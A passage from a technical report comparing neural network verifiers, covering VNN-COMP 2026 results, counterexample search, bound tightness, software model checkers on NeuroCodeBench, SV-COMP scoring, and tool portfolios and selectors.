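Two tools that both split neurons can solve different tasks because they split in a different order, even if they use the same bounds and solver. The better order may depend on the time limit. Khedr and colleagues tested this in PEREGRiNN, which starts from a relaxed version of the task that a linear program can solve. The solution shows roughly how far each neuron is from behaving like a real ReLU, and the tool next splits the neuron that is furthest off in the earliest open layer. In one version, the linear program also kept these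 discrepancies small and pushed the remaining ones towards the early layers. This version proved more properties than one that only checked whether a solution existed, but only with time limits above about 1.2 seconds. The tool did worse when the linear program pushed the discrepancies towards later layers instead.

### Finding counterexamples and proving that none exist

SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100, as many as α,β-CROWN, but verified nothing. The benchmark excludes tasks that CROWN alone can verify, so SuperSimple's first attempt at a proof was bound to fail on almost all the remaining tasks. It includes some tasks with counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound tools. The benchmark therefore tests SuperSimple's search for counterexamples much better than it tests its bounds.

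NNV searches for counterexamples by testing a fixed number of sample points, while N2v follows gradients. The table gives the number of counterexamples each found.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Most found by any tool | NNV (sampling) | N2v (gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 47 | 38 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 645 | 644 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 33 | 12 | 32 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9,408 | 39 | 10 | 35 |

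Sampling gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If a violation requires every one of $n$ inputs to be in the upper half of its range, a random point satisfies this with probability $2^{-n}$, which is 1 in 32 for five inputs, about one in a billion for 30, and practically zero for an image. A gradient gives the direction in which to move all pixels at once, so gradient search is much less affected by the number of inputs. But it can get stuck at a point where every small step leads away from a violation, even though one exists elsewhere in the box. When the box has few dimensions and wide ranges, random points cover it well and avoid that problem. SuperSimple, which also follows gradients, found 38 of the 47 counterexamples on ACAS Xu as well.

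A tool can miss counterexamples even when a network has few inputs. On cersyve, a control benchmark with two to six inputs, N2v found all six counterexamples and NNV found four. A violation may occupy such a small part of the box that even good coverage misses it.

Tools that prove the same number of properties can also differ widely in how many counterexamples they find. On SoundnessBench, five tools each verified 14 properties, but α,β-CROWN found 45 of the planted counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13, PyRAT 7 and CORA none. SuperSimple's plain gradient search also found none. The traffic-sign benchmark is hard because its networks use the sign function, which outputs only −1 or 1. The function's slope is zero wherever it is defined, so an ordinary gradient gives the search no direction. This probably helps explain why only three tools solved any of these tasks, all by finding counterexamples.

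The totals for nnenum are easy to misread for the same reason. It solved all 60 LinearizeNN tasks but only 22 of 180 on the CORA benchmark, mainly because it found just one counterexample, while the leading tools found 127. It completed 21 proofs, compared with 25 for the leading tools, so the low total does not show that its exact sets cannot cope with larger networks. A user who ran nnenum together with almost any gradient search would solve nearly as many of these tasks as with a leading tool.

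A benchmark's proposers choose its tasks, and so decide how much finding counterexamples counts relative to proving properties. On safeNLP, 61% of the tasks have counterexamples. Almost none do on the ViT benchmark, because its proposers removed every task on which a gradient attack succeeded, and all the solved tasks there are proofs. A tool that is good at only one of these skills can therefore look strong on one benchmark and useless on another.

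### Tight bounds and fast bounds

A verifier can use its time to compute tight bounds or to bound many subproblems loosely. Exact set methods compute the tightest bounds. If a neuron could be either active or inactive on the current set, they split the set in two and propagate both pieces without approximation, which can require solving a linear program for each piece. Bound propagation is inexact but consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process a large batch of subproblems at once.

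On one of the harder tasks in the LinearizeNN benchmark, nnenum took 146 seconds on a CPU, while PyRAT, with a GPU available, took 1.58. Nnenum still solved all 60 tasks because the time limit averaged 15 minutes per task. Under the 30-second limit of the CORA benchmark, it would have run out of time on 18 of them, going by the running times that Ladner and colleagues list. PyRAT would have run out of time on none, since it never took more than 1.6 seconds. A generous limit can therefore hide a difference between methods that would appear under a stricter one, in this case as a gap of 30 percentage points in tasks solved.

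Tight bounds can also save time. On ACAS Xu, nnenum verified all 139 properties that the leading tools verified, more than CORA (137), Bright (133) or ACT (132), although all three had a GPU. nnenum proved one of these properties in 2.1 seconds, while Bright took 50 seconds and NNV did not finish. On another, nnenum took 77.5 seconds and PyRAT less than two. The faster approach therefore varies from task to task, even within one benchmark.

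On the malware benchmark, network size perfectly predicts where the exact approach of N2v and nnenum fails. The benchmark applies the same 50 properties to three networks of increasing size, and running times jump from one network to the next. Together, the competition's tools verified 40 properties on the first network, 39 on the second and 42 on the third. N2v verified all 40 on the first, in about 16 seconds each, and none on the other two. Nnenum verified all 79 on the first two, in about 8 seconds each on the first and 18 on the second, and none on the third. NNV, which also uses star sets but begins with a coarse approximation, verified 119 of the 121, though it typically took between 40 and 70 seconds. The results don't show whether N2v and nnenum ran out of time or memory.

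Tightness also depends on which relationships between values a method preserves. The extended track's isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark uses the new VNN-LIB format, in which a property can relate several networks to each other. PyRAT verified 40 of the benchmark's properties and Vibecheck 34, although Vibecheck was ahead of PyRAT by more than 400 tasks on the regular track. PyRAT's team attributes the tool's ability to handle such properties to its relational zonotopes. However, PyRAT found none of the benchmark's four counterexamples, and Vibecheck found all of them.

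Verifiers may also give up some rigour for speed. PyRAT guards against rounding errors only when it runs on a CPU. It ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and switched to one with a GPU in 2026. It could still have used the new machine's CPU, so we can't tell from the machine type alone which processor it used for each benchmark.

Bright, which came seventh, took 4.7 seconds to find a proof on the CORA benchmark that no other tool found. Nobody has reported why only Bright succeeded, but it may be because Bright can pass difficult subproblems to an exact mixed-integer solver. If the proof is correct, it raises the minimum size of the union on the regular track from 3,167 to 3,168 tasks.

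### Zeros that have nothing to do with the method

If a tool solves no task on a benchmark, it may have been run and failed, or its team may never have entered that benchmark. The result tables don't distinguish the two cases, because Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a benchmark's table if it timed out on every task. To tell them apart, the next table combines each team's own list of benchmarks with the results for the 24 benchmarks of the regular track.

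| Tool | Entered | Solved at least one task | Entered but solved nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 11 | 11 | – |
| SobolBox | 11 | 11 | – |
| ACT | 14 | 11 | robustly trained classifiers, Tiny ImageNet, VGGNet16 |
| CORA | 17 | 13 | robustly trained classifiers, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, NN4Sys |
| NeuralSAT | 24 | 22 | LSNC, traffic signs |
| N2v | 24 | 20 | LSNC, traffic signs, VGGNet16, YOLO |
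| NNV | 24 | 19 | SoundnessBench, traffic signs, VGGNet16, ViT, YOLO |
| SuperSimple | 24 | 16 | cGAN, Collins RUL, LSNC, Metaroom, TLLVerifyBench, traffic signs, VGGNet16, ViT |

Bright is missing from the results on 13 benchmarks because it was not entered in any of them. The tool is still under development and supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. Its absence from ViT is therefore not evidence of how well its branch and bound would work on a transformer. CORA's team did enter CIFAR-100, but CORA is missing from those results because it solved none of the instances.

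The lists aren't fully reliable either. Nnenum's 2026 list is identical to its 2025 list and omits cersyve and malbeware, even though nnenum solved tasks in both. For this reason, nnenum is not in the table.

A tool may score zero on a benchmark for reasons other than its algorithm. SuperSimple solved none of the 62 tasks in Collins RUL, a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts, while seven other tools solved them all. SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples without using the network's gradients, so SuperSimple's gradient search should probably have found at least some of them. A problem with loading or running the networks is more plausible than a total failure of both the search and the bounds, but the published report gives no reason.

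Some developers name such limits. Agate could not handle network operations whose output shape depends on the input, and its reader for property files did not accept strict inequalities. SobolBox returns "unknown" if more than 21,201 inputs can vary, because its method for generating sample points is not defined beyond that number. Nnenum's team reduced the memory needed for convolutional layers in 2026 and added partial support for residual connections, which carry values past one or more layers. Each of these changes could alter which tasks a tool solves without any new idea about verification.

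When a tool scores zero because it cannot load a network, that zero matters to a user choosing which tools to install, since the tool will not help with that network. It is only weak evidence that two algorithms have different strengths. Some of the apparent complementarity between methods could disappear once all tools read the same files and support the same layers.

### Tuning, and a benchmark with 80 tasks

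Teams differ in how far they adapt their settings to each benchmark. NNV's team adjusts the order and precision of its set computations to the size of the networks, and PyRAT has several modes and set representations. Agate's author changed only the number of subproblems the tool processes at once on large models, and NeuralSAT runs without tuning.

Kaulen and colleagues list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for 2025 as Ladner and colleagues do for 2026. Unless one of the entries is wrong, NeuralSAT ran on the 2026 tasks with unchanged code. It still solved 2,637 of them, 646 more than NNV with its adapted settings, so tuning can't make up for every difference between tools.

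Who proposed the benchmarks may explain much of α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN solved 527 more tasks, and its team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks on the regular track, one of them with collaborators. These seven have 30% of the tasks but account for 311 of the 527, or 59% of the lead. The developers may have tuned their tool more thoroughly on tasks they knew well, but teams also tend to propose benchmarks that their latest methods were made for. The ViT benchmark, for instance, grew out of the α,β-CROWN team's work on networks with functions other than ReLU. Proposing a benchmark doesn't guarantee doing well on it, though. CORA came eighth on the benchmark that its team proposed.

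The sharpest reversal of 2026 is on LSNC, another benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team. In it, a neural network controls a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. A second network computes a Lyapunov function $V$, a kind of energy that must keep falling for the drone to settle into a stable state. Each task is to determine whether the stability condition holds everywhere in a ring $c_1<V(x)<c_2$. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 tasks. NNV came next with nine, followed by PyRAT with eight.

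Five of the 13 tools did not enter LSNC. Of those that did, NeuralSAT, N2v and SuperSimple solved no tasks, not even those for which NNV found counterexamples by sampling in about seven seconds. That points to a technical problem. NNV and PyRAT found counterexamples, so they could evidently read the tasks, but they verified none of the 68 true properties.

Input splitting ought to suit a network with six inputs, so the number of inputs doesn't explain this. The shape of the region may matter. Because the region is a ring, a verifier has to start from a box that also contains points outside it. The verifier splits this box into smaller ones and must show, for each, either that $V$ is outside the permitted range or that the stability condition holds. Loose bounds on $V$ would make both hard to show near the edges of the ring.

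The tasks also had short time limits, averaging about 27 seconds, and α,β-CROWN's proofs took between 13 and 16 seconds. In 2025, its team introduced Clip-and-Verify, a technique that discards parts of a subproblem already shown to be safe and tightens the bounds on the rest. Kaulen and colleagues repeat the team's claim that this reduces the running time by more than half when verifying Lyapunov functions. Without it, many of these proofs might have come close to the limit or exceeded it. But Vibecheck's proofs were faster, at 9 to 12 seconds, and its description doesn't mention the technique.

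Neither competition report explains the result. Running PyRAT and NNV on the same 68 tasks with a limit of several minutes would show whether they only needed more time.

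## Do software model checkers and control-system tools show the same pattern?

In the 2026 competition, one tool solved nearly every task and the others added little. Tools that verify ordinary software behave differently on neural networks written as C code. The best of eight solved 41% of the tasks, and together they solved between 42% and 56%. The tool with the most correct answers also gave the most wrong ones. A separate yearly comparison covers networks that control a physical system, but it does not rank its tools and supports weaker conclusions.

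### From a network to a formula

An ONNX file doesn't fix every detail of how a computer will run the network, such as the order of the additions, but C code does. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with the activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$. In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. This property fails in a program that uses 32-bit arithmetic, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994.

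A bounded model checker turns a program and its property into one large logical formula. Take the neuron $x_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ from the two-neuron network, with the same input ranges and the property that its output never exceeds 2. In C, with both weights equal to 1, it could look like this:

```c
float h = -1.0f;
for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++)
    h = h + w[i] * x[i];
float y = h > 0.0f ? h : 0.0f;
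assert(y <= 2.0f);
```

The checker first removes the loop by copying its body once for each pass, here twice. The program overwrites `h` on each pass, so the checker gives every version its own name. It then adds the input ranges and the opposite of the property:

$$\begin{aligned}
&h_0=-1,\quad h_1=h_0\oplus x_1,\quad h_2=h_1\oplus x_2,\\
&y=\begin{cases}h_2&\text{if }h_2>0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\\
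&-1\le x_1\le 1,\quad -2\le x_2\le 2,\quad y>2
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for 32-bit addition, including its rounding. A solver looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. There are none, so the property holds. If the program had asserted $y<2$, the last condition would be $y\ge 2$, and the solver could return the counterexample $x_1=1$, $x_2=2$.

The solver can work on such a formula bit by bit, representing each number as 32 true-or-false variables and each addition as a circuit of logic gates. The answer is then exact for the program as written, but finding it takes a lot of computation. A layer that connects 256 neurons to 256 others has 65,536 multiplications, each with its own circuit, whereas bound propagation handles the whole layer with a few matrix operations.

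The method is called bounded because the checker copies each loop only a limited number of times. If a loop could run longer than that, the checker may find errors but can't rule them out. The loops in a simple network run a known number of times, so the checker can unroll them completely unless the formula becomes too large.

Library calls cause a different problem. Many activation functions need an exponential or a hyperbolic tangent from C's mathematical library, `math.h`, and the checker may not have the code for these library functions. The tool CBMC lets most of them return an arbitrary number, sometimes within a sensible range. A checker working this way could treat $e^0$ as 0 and report that a property such as $e^x\ge x+1$ is violated, although this violation never occurs when the program runs. The tool 2LS avoids such mistakes by returning "unknown" when it detects a mathematical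 function it doesn't support.

### Eight tools on NeuroCodeBench

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) is the first version of a benchmark for such code, with 32 networks and 607 properties. Version 2.0 has 912 tasks, with 450 properties that hold and 462 that do not. The tasks range from single functions, through layers with 2 to 10 values, to complete networks. Four groups of networks are synthetic, and two come from VNN-COMP 2022.

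The right answers are known in advance. For the single functions, Manino and colleagues tested every possible 32-bit input. They built other tasks so that the answer follows from the design. For the VNN-COMP tasks, they reran the known counterexamples on the C code and dropped two of 208 tasks because none of their counterexamples still worked. Where no counterexample existed, they had to trust the network verifiers that reported that the property was true.

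The researchers ran eight software verifiers with the settings that each tool's developers had chosen for the 2024 Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, one of the eight tools, but they did not change it for the study.

The last two columns of the table show these results scored with the SV-COMP and VNN-COMP point systems, without scaling between benchmarks. A false alarm is a report that a true property is violated, and a wrong proof is a claim that a false property holds.

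| Tool | Verified | Falsified | False alarms | Wrong proofs | Solved | SV-COMP points | VNN-COMP points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 0 | 371 | −1,499 | −14,440 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 162 | 238 | 1,620 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 0 | 115 | −1,153 | −11,150 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 49 | −247 | −1,010 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 55 | 370 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 0 | 36 | −147 | −1,440 |
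| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 26 | 140 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 15 | 90 |

CBMC solved more than twice as many tasks as ESBMC, but either scoring rule would rank CBMC last and ESBMC first. At VNN-COMP 2026, by contrast, the same tools led by score and by number of instances solved.

Some of CBMC's correct answers are also weaker evidence of its ability than they seem. Of the 58 tasks about mathematical functions, only 16 have a counterexample, yet CBMC reported a violation on at least 46. A tool that reports violations this often will be right about most of the false properties even without analysing the functions. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the known result, even if its counterexample was invalid. VNN-COMP would have rejected any invalid counterexamples, so CBMC's points in the last column are a best case.

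CBMC at least supplies full counterexamples that a user can check, but Pinaka supplies none, so its 82 false alarms are harder to filter out.

### How much the union adds

Manino and colleagues give each tool's total for each kind of task, but not the union. The next table shows the number of correct answers, with the number of wrong ones in brackets. For each kind, the union is at least the best tool's total and at most the sum over all eight tools or the number of tasks, whichever is smaller.

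| Kind of task | Tasks | CBMC | ESBMC | Pinaka | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 69 (7) | 72 | 59 (13) | 72–86 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 (33) | 27 | 19 (36) | 27–57 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 (33) | 25 | 22 (33) | 25–58 |
| Networks with limited sensitivity to input changes | 108 | 55 | 16 | 14 | 55–85 |
| Encoded logic formulas | 96 | 41 (24) | 16 | 1 | 41–58 |
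| Approximations of a polynomial | 96 | 45 | 6 | 0 | 45–51 |
| Error-correcting (Hopfield) networks | 80 | 36 (24) | 0 | 0 | 36–38 |
| Reinforcement learning (VNN-COMP) | 296 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Probability density (VNN-COMP) | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 912 | 371 (121) | 162 | 115 (82) | 381–513 |

The coverage gap is therefore between 1.1 and 15.6 percentage points. Even at the upper limit, 399 tasks remain that no tool solved.

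The gap is zero on the two sets taken from VNN-COMP, as it was on most of that competition's benchmarks in 2026, but here only because seven of the eight tools solved nothing. The eighth, CBMC, solved only 80 of the 331 tasks. Network size partly explains these results. The networks have between 64 and 512 neurons, which Manino and colleagues place at the upper limit of what software verifiers can handle. Of the 16 tasks that ESBMC solved on the networks with limited sensitivity, ten used the smallest networks, which have layers of four neurons.

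For the smallest programs, exhaustive testing worked better than any of these tools. It settled all 211 tasks about single functions and polynomial approximations, while the eight tools together solved at most 166 of them, so including it in the pool would add at least 45 tasks to the union. However, it did not have to meet the 15-minute limit, and it is practical only because each of these programs has so few possible inputs.

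Wrong answers are a much bigger problem in this union than in VNN-COMP's. One or more tools gave a wrong answer on at least 140 of the 912 tasks (15%). The tools gave nearly all their wrong answers within the first few seconds, while their correct ones were spread more evenly over the 15 minutes. A user who ran all the tools at once and accepted the first answer would therefore tend to get the wrong answers.

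Using only the four tools that made no mistakes (ESBMC, CPAchecker, 2LS and DIVINE) avoids this but covers far fewer tasks. Together they solved between 162 and 204 tasks. ESBMC alone solved 162, so the gap between it and all four together is at most 4.6 points.

### Results that change with the library and the version

Manino and colleagues also gave the tools the C source code of the mathematical functions from the MUSL library. CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25, while its solved tasks fell only from 371 to 354. Pinaka's false alarms fell from 82 to 5, and it solved eight more tasks. But 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer returned "unknown" on all 912 tasks, including those that call no mathematical function. CPAchecker solved nine more tasks but went from no false alarms to 17. A user would therefore have to prepare several versions of the same task to get the best results from each tool.

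Older versions of ESBMC show that a count of solved tasks can be misleading. The 2023 version solved 436 tasks, 65 more than CBMC did in the main comparison, but gave 295 wrong answers. It reported 555 properties as true, although only 450 are. The developers traced the surplus to an error in a proof method called k-induction, which they discovered only after NeuroCodeBench was released. The 2024 version solved 162 tasks and gave no wrong answers. Adding the 2023 version to the pool could have enlarged the union by hundreds of tasks just because it reported so many properties as true.

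### NeuroCodeBench in the software competition

NeuroCodeBench became part of SV-COMP's official task collection in November 2023, according to *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024). Developers could therefore examine the tasks before the 2024 edition. Manino and colleagues report that most tools then gave far fewer wrong answers, and that some developers informally reported fixing errors in response to the benchmark.

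The 2026 edition added version 2.0, which had a smaller effect. Some tools improved, but ESBMC solved fewer tasks. Its 2025 version solved 231 with ten wrong answers, while its 2026 version solved 114 with no wrong answers and ran out of time on the other 798.

Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, group the 36,402 C tasks of SV-COMP 2026 into broad categories and give no separate totals for neural networks. The closest category, floating-point programs, has only 429 tasks with a violation, too few to include all 462 from NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The SV-COMP (2026) results page lists ESBMC-kind, a variant of ESBMC, with the highest score in that category, 1,009 of a possible 2,371. CBMC, which took part without its developers' support, scored −785. Only wrong answers can make a score negative, so CBMC's weakness isn't limited to neural networks.

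The two competitions differ mainly in how they establish that an answer is right:

| | VNN-COMP 2026 | SV-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 10 | 2 |
| Correct counterexample | 10 | 1 |
| False alarm | −150 | −16 |
| Wrong proof | −150 | −32 |
| Right answer | generally unknown | recorded in advance |
| Evidence for a proof | none | a witness, in some categories |
| Evidence for a counterexample | an input that the organisers rerun | a witness that another program checks |
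| Scaling | by the best tool's points | by the number of tasks |

The penalties in SV-COMP and VNN-COMP discourage guessing about equally. In SV-COMP, a tool gains points on average only if more than 16 of 17 answers are right, compared with 15 of 16 in VNN-COMP. But SV-COMP awards twice as many points for a correct proof as for a correct counterexample, and deducts twice as many for a wrong proof as for a wrong counterexample. This is why PeSCo, whose errors were all wrong proofs, falls behind UAutomizer under SV-COMP's scoring but not under VNN-COMP's.

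SV-COMP records the right answer to each task in advance, which would have settled a case like ACT's unconfirmed answers on ViT. But this also means no tool can score on an SV-COMP task until its answer is known. VNN-COMP can include open problems, where a new verifier would be most useful.

A witness is a file that helps a second tool, the validator, check an answer. For a violation, it describes how the program reaches the error. For a proof, it can state conditions that always hold at certain points in the program, so the validator doesn't have to find them again. In 2026, validators had five minutes of processor time for a proof and 90 seconds for a violation. If a witness is required and no validator confirms it, a correct answer scores no points.

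This rule can change which tool appears to have solved the most tasks. In the category that includes the floating-point programs, CPAchecker received points for 8,053 tasks and ESBMC-kind for 7,273. But ESBMC-kind also gave 2,456 correct answers that no validator confirmed, while CPAchecker gave 365. If all correct answers are counted, ESBMC-kind leads by 9,729 to 8,418. A union of SV-COMP results also depends on whether unconfirmed answers count as solved.

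Witnesses offer less protection for network code than the rule suggests, because SV-COMP has no supported witness format for proofs about floating-point programs or arrays. In those categories, a proof earns points if it agrees with the recorded answer. A new network has no recorded answer, so its users would find such a proof as hard to check as one from VNN-COMP.

### Networks inside a control loop

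A network that controls a vehicle or a pendulum affects its own later inputs. It takes the current state $x$ and outputs a control signal $u=N(x)$, which helps determine the next state it receives. A tool has to enclose all the states the system could reach over many steps and show that none is unsafe.

To verify a control loop, a tool must track how the control signal depends on the state, as well as bounding the network's output tightly. Suppose the next state is $x+u$ and the network computes $u=-0.5x$ exactly, so each step halves the state. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and both ranges are exact. But if a tool adds them as though $x$ and $u$ were independent, it gets a next state between −1.5 and 1.5, when the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps, its range extends to about 58 in each direction, although the state is within 0.001 of zero. VNN-COMP's tasks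 don't test whether tools track this dependence over repeated steps, so a high rank there is weak evidence of success on control loops.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for control systems in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) ran on 12 benchmarks. A tool can run on a benchmark without solving it, so these counts alone don't set a lower limit on the union, the number of benchmarks solved by at least one tool.

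Because the tools aren't ranked, a team can skip a benchmark without losing a place, so a missing result is weak evidence that the tool failed. Teams may also set up the same problem in different ways. In the 2025 edition, immrax used a different abstraction from the other tools, which led to different results on two benchmarks, a single pendulum and an attitude control problem. If two tools analyse different versions of the pendulum problem, their combined successes aren't a union over the same tasks.

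The small number of benchmarks adds to the uncertainty, because solving one more of the 12 would raise a tool's coverage by 8.3 percentage points, more than the largest possible gap on VNN-COMP's regular track in 2026. The union would be meaningful only if all four tools analysed the same model of each system, over the same number of steps and within the same time limit.

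## Can a user obtain the coverage of the union?

Researchers calculate union coverage from completed runs in which each tool had a machine to itself and the full time limit. A user with a new network has a limited budget and doesn't know which tool will succeed. In the one published test on equal hardware, three tools sharing a machine still solved up to 1.6 percentage points more of the tasks than the best of them did with the whole machine. Predicting which tool to use works well for ordinary software but has been tried much less for networks. Automatic tuning has helped in some studies and made results worse in another. The leading verifiers now include so many methods that any one of them offers much of what a portfolio used to.

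### Several tools on one machine

A parallel portfolio starts several tools on the same task and stops them all as soon as one returns "verified" or "falsified". *Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) presents a program that does this with α,β-CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet and Oval-BaB. The program installs each tool in its own environment, gives them all the same interface and divides the processor cores equally among them. Each tool that needs a GPU gets one to itself.

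To choose the tools, Spek used a method called Hydra, which builds a portfolio one member at a time and judges each candidate by how much it improves the portfolio. Suppose the first tool solves three tasks in 5 seconds each and runs out of time on a fourth, and a timeout counts as 3,000 seconds. Candidate X solves only the fourth task, in 20 seconds. Candidate Y solves the first three in one second each. Y is much better alone, but Hydra picks X, because adding Y leaves the total time at $1+1+1+3000=3003$ seconds, while adding X brings it down to $5+5+5+20=35$. Hydra's measure of improvement is a version of marginal contribution that also takes time into account.

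Spek's machine had 32 processor cores and two GPUs. In a portfolio of three tools, each had about ten cores, and the two that use a GPU had one each. Each tool also ran alone with the whole machine. The portfolio had no more hardware or time than a tool running alone, so its gains don't come from extra resources.

The tasks were 2,500 robustness properties of MNIST networks, 3,300 of CIFAR-10 networks and the 32 tasks of TLLVerifyBench. The time limit was five minutes for each MNIST or CIFAR-10 task and ten minutes for each TLLVerifyBench task. α,β-CROWN was the best single tool on all three sets. The table shows the number of solved tasks and the total running time, which counts every unsolved task at its full time limit.

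| Data set | α,β-CROWN alone | Portfolio, default settings | Portfolio, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,401 in 15.3 h | 2,408 in 10.3 h | 2,396 in 11.1 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,818 in 46.7 h | 2,870 in 42.5 h | 2,492 in 73.9 h |
| TLLVerifyBench | 22 in 1.73 h | 22 in 1.72 h | 22 in 1.71 h |

With default settings, the portfolio solved only seven more MNIST tasks than α,β-CROWN but took a third less time. On CIFAR-10, it solved 52 more tasks in 9% less time. Spek doesn't report how many tasks at least one of the four tools would have solved if each had a whole machine, so we can't tell how much of the union the portfolio solved.

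The time saved on MNIST came mostly from nnenum, which was the fastest tool on 90% of the tasks that the portfolio solved. α,β-CROWN was the fastest on less than 1%, about 22 tasks, although it solved the most tasks when each tool ran alone. Its median time was 9.4 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for nnenum. The two tools also combine well because nnenum runs only on the CPU, while α,β-CROWN does much of its computation on a GPU. Two tools that need the same GPU would interfere with each other more, and Spek notes that large networks quickly exhaust a GPU's memory even with small batches.

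Many of the failures on CIFAR-10 were tool errors that had little to do with the verification methods. Nnenum stopped with an error on 82% of the tasks, and α,β-CROWN on 9%. For the portfolio, Spek recorded errors on 13% of the tasks, nearly all of the 430 that the portfolio left unsolved. Oval-BaB never crashed when it ran alone, so it presumably ran out of time on these tasks while the other tools crashed. Supporting more kinds of networks might have helped the portfolio more than adding a fourth tool.

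A portfolio that stops at the first answer can also return a wrong result if just one of its tools is unsound. A user can quickly check a counterexample but not a proof, so it is safest to accept only counterexamples from tools whose soundness is in doubt.

### Half the time each

A user with only one processor can run two tools one after the other, each for half the time. Whether this solves more tasks than running the better tool for the full time depends on how many tasks the better tool solves in the second half. The next table gives invented running times in seconds for two tools on eight tasks. A dash means the tool never finishes.

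| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 11 | 24 | 40 | 52 | – | – |
| B | 8 | 3 | – | – | 18 | – | 20 | 28 |

With 60 seconds per task, A alone solves six tasks and B alone solves five. If each gets 30 seconds, A solves tasks 1 to 4 and B adds 5, 7 and 8, for a total of seven. Compared with running A alone, the split loses task 6, which A needs 52 seconds to solve, but gains tasks 7 and 8. The union of their results with 60 seconds each would cover all eight tasks.

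With 30 seconds per task, the result is reversed. A alone solves four tasks. If A and B get 15 seconds each, A solves three and B adds none, because B needs at least 18 seconds for every task that A hasn't solved.

In general, let $g$ be the number of tasks that B solves in half the time and A would not solve even in the full time. Let $s$ be the number that A solves only in the second half of its time and B does not solve in half the time. The split solves

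$$|R_A(L)|-s+g$$

tasks, so it beats A alone exactly when $g>s$. In the example, $g=2$ and $s=1$ with a limit of 60 seconds, and $g=0$ and $s=1$ with a limit of 30.

Both cases occur with real verifiers. In the comparison by König and colleagues, β-CROWN lost only two MNIST tasks when its limit fell from an hour to 77 seconds, so $s$ would be at most 2 if it gave up half an hour. The other GPU tools solved 61 tasks that β-CROWN missed in the full hour, and they would need to solve only three of those in that half hour for the split to solve more tasks overall. On LSNC, the drone benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026, a split would probably solve fewer tasks. α,β-CROWN's proofs there took about half the limit, so a split would cut off many of them, and only Vibecheck could replace them.

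A user who can exceed the original time limit can start with the best tool and try the others only on the tasks it leaves open, which takes less computing than running all the tools at once. On the regular track of 2026, α,β-CROWN left 208 tasks open and gave a wrong answer on one. Based on each benchmark's average limit, a second tool would need at most about 8.5 hours for all 208, compared with a total limit of 132 hours for the whole track. Running all twelve other tools on the open tasks would take about 100 hours, or roughly 300 dollars at three dollars an hour. This would solve at least four more tasks, not counting ACT's unconfirmed answers on ViT, and at most 208.

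That estimate leaves out the work of installing thirteen tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, CORA and NNV need a MATLAB licence, and several others need a Gurobi licence. PyRAT's source code is closed, and its licence is free only for academic research.

### Predicting which tool will succeed

A user could instead try to pick the right tool for each task and give it the whole machine. A program that makes this choice is called an algorithm selector. Its developers run every tool on a set of training tasks, describe each task by its features, and train a model to predict from those features how well each tool will do.

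Leeson and Dwyer built such a selector, called Graves, for programs written in C. It turns each program into a graph, and a graph neural network predicts a score for each verifier. Graves solved 9.3% more test tasks than the best single tool. Even a perfect selector would have failed on 106 of the test tasks, because none of the available tools solved them. SATzilla, the selector for SAT solvers, closed about two thirds of the gap between the best single solver and a perfect selector.

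Spek describes a counterpart for neural networks called Goose, a 2022 program that combines algorithm selection with two other techniques. One estimates how likely a task is to have a counterexample, and the other tries tools with short time limits first and then with longer ones. Goose reduced verification time, but at the end of 2023 it had no public version that users could install. Auto-Verify does not select tools for individual tasks.

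A selector for networks might be fairly simple. The network file lists the operations that a tool must support, and the property file shows how many inputs can vary and by how much. Computing bounds once, without splitting, would also show how many neurons are open. In König and colleagues' experiments, choosing a tool by data set alone would have closed 84% of the gap between the best GPU tool and the union. Some of the data for training a selector is available, since VNN-COMP publishes every tool's result on every task.

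The 2026 results give much less reason to build a selector. Choosing the best tool for each benchmark in hindsight would have added only one task to α,β-CROWN's total, again excluding ACT. A selector would also sometimes pick a tool that fails on a task α,β-CROWN would have solved. With such a strong default, it would have to be right almost every time it recommended another tool. Selectors also go out of date, because developers release new versions of their tools every year and the strengths a selector has learned to rely on may disappear.

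### Tuning one tool automatically

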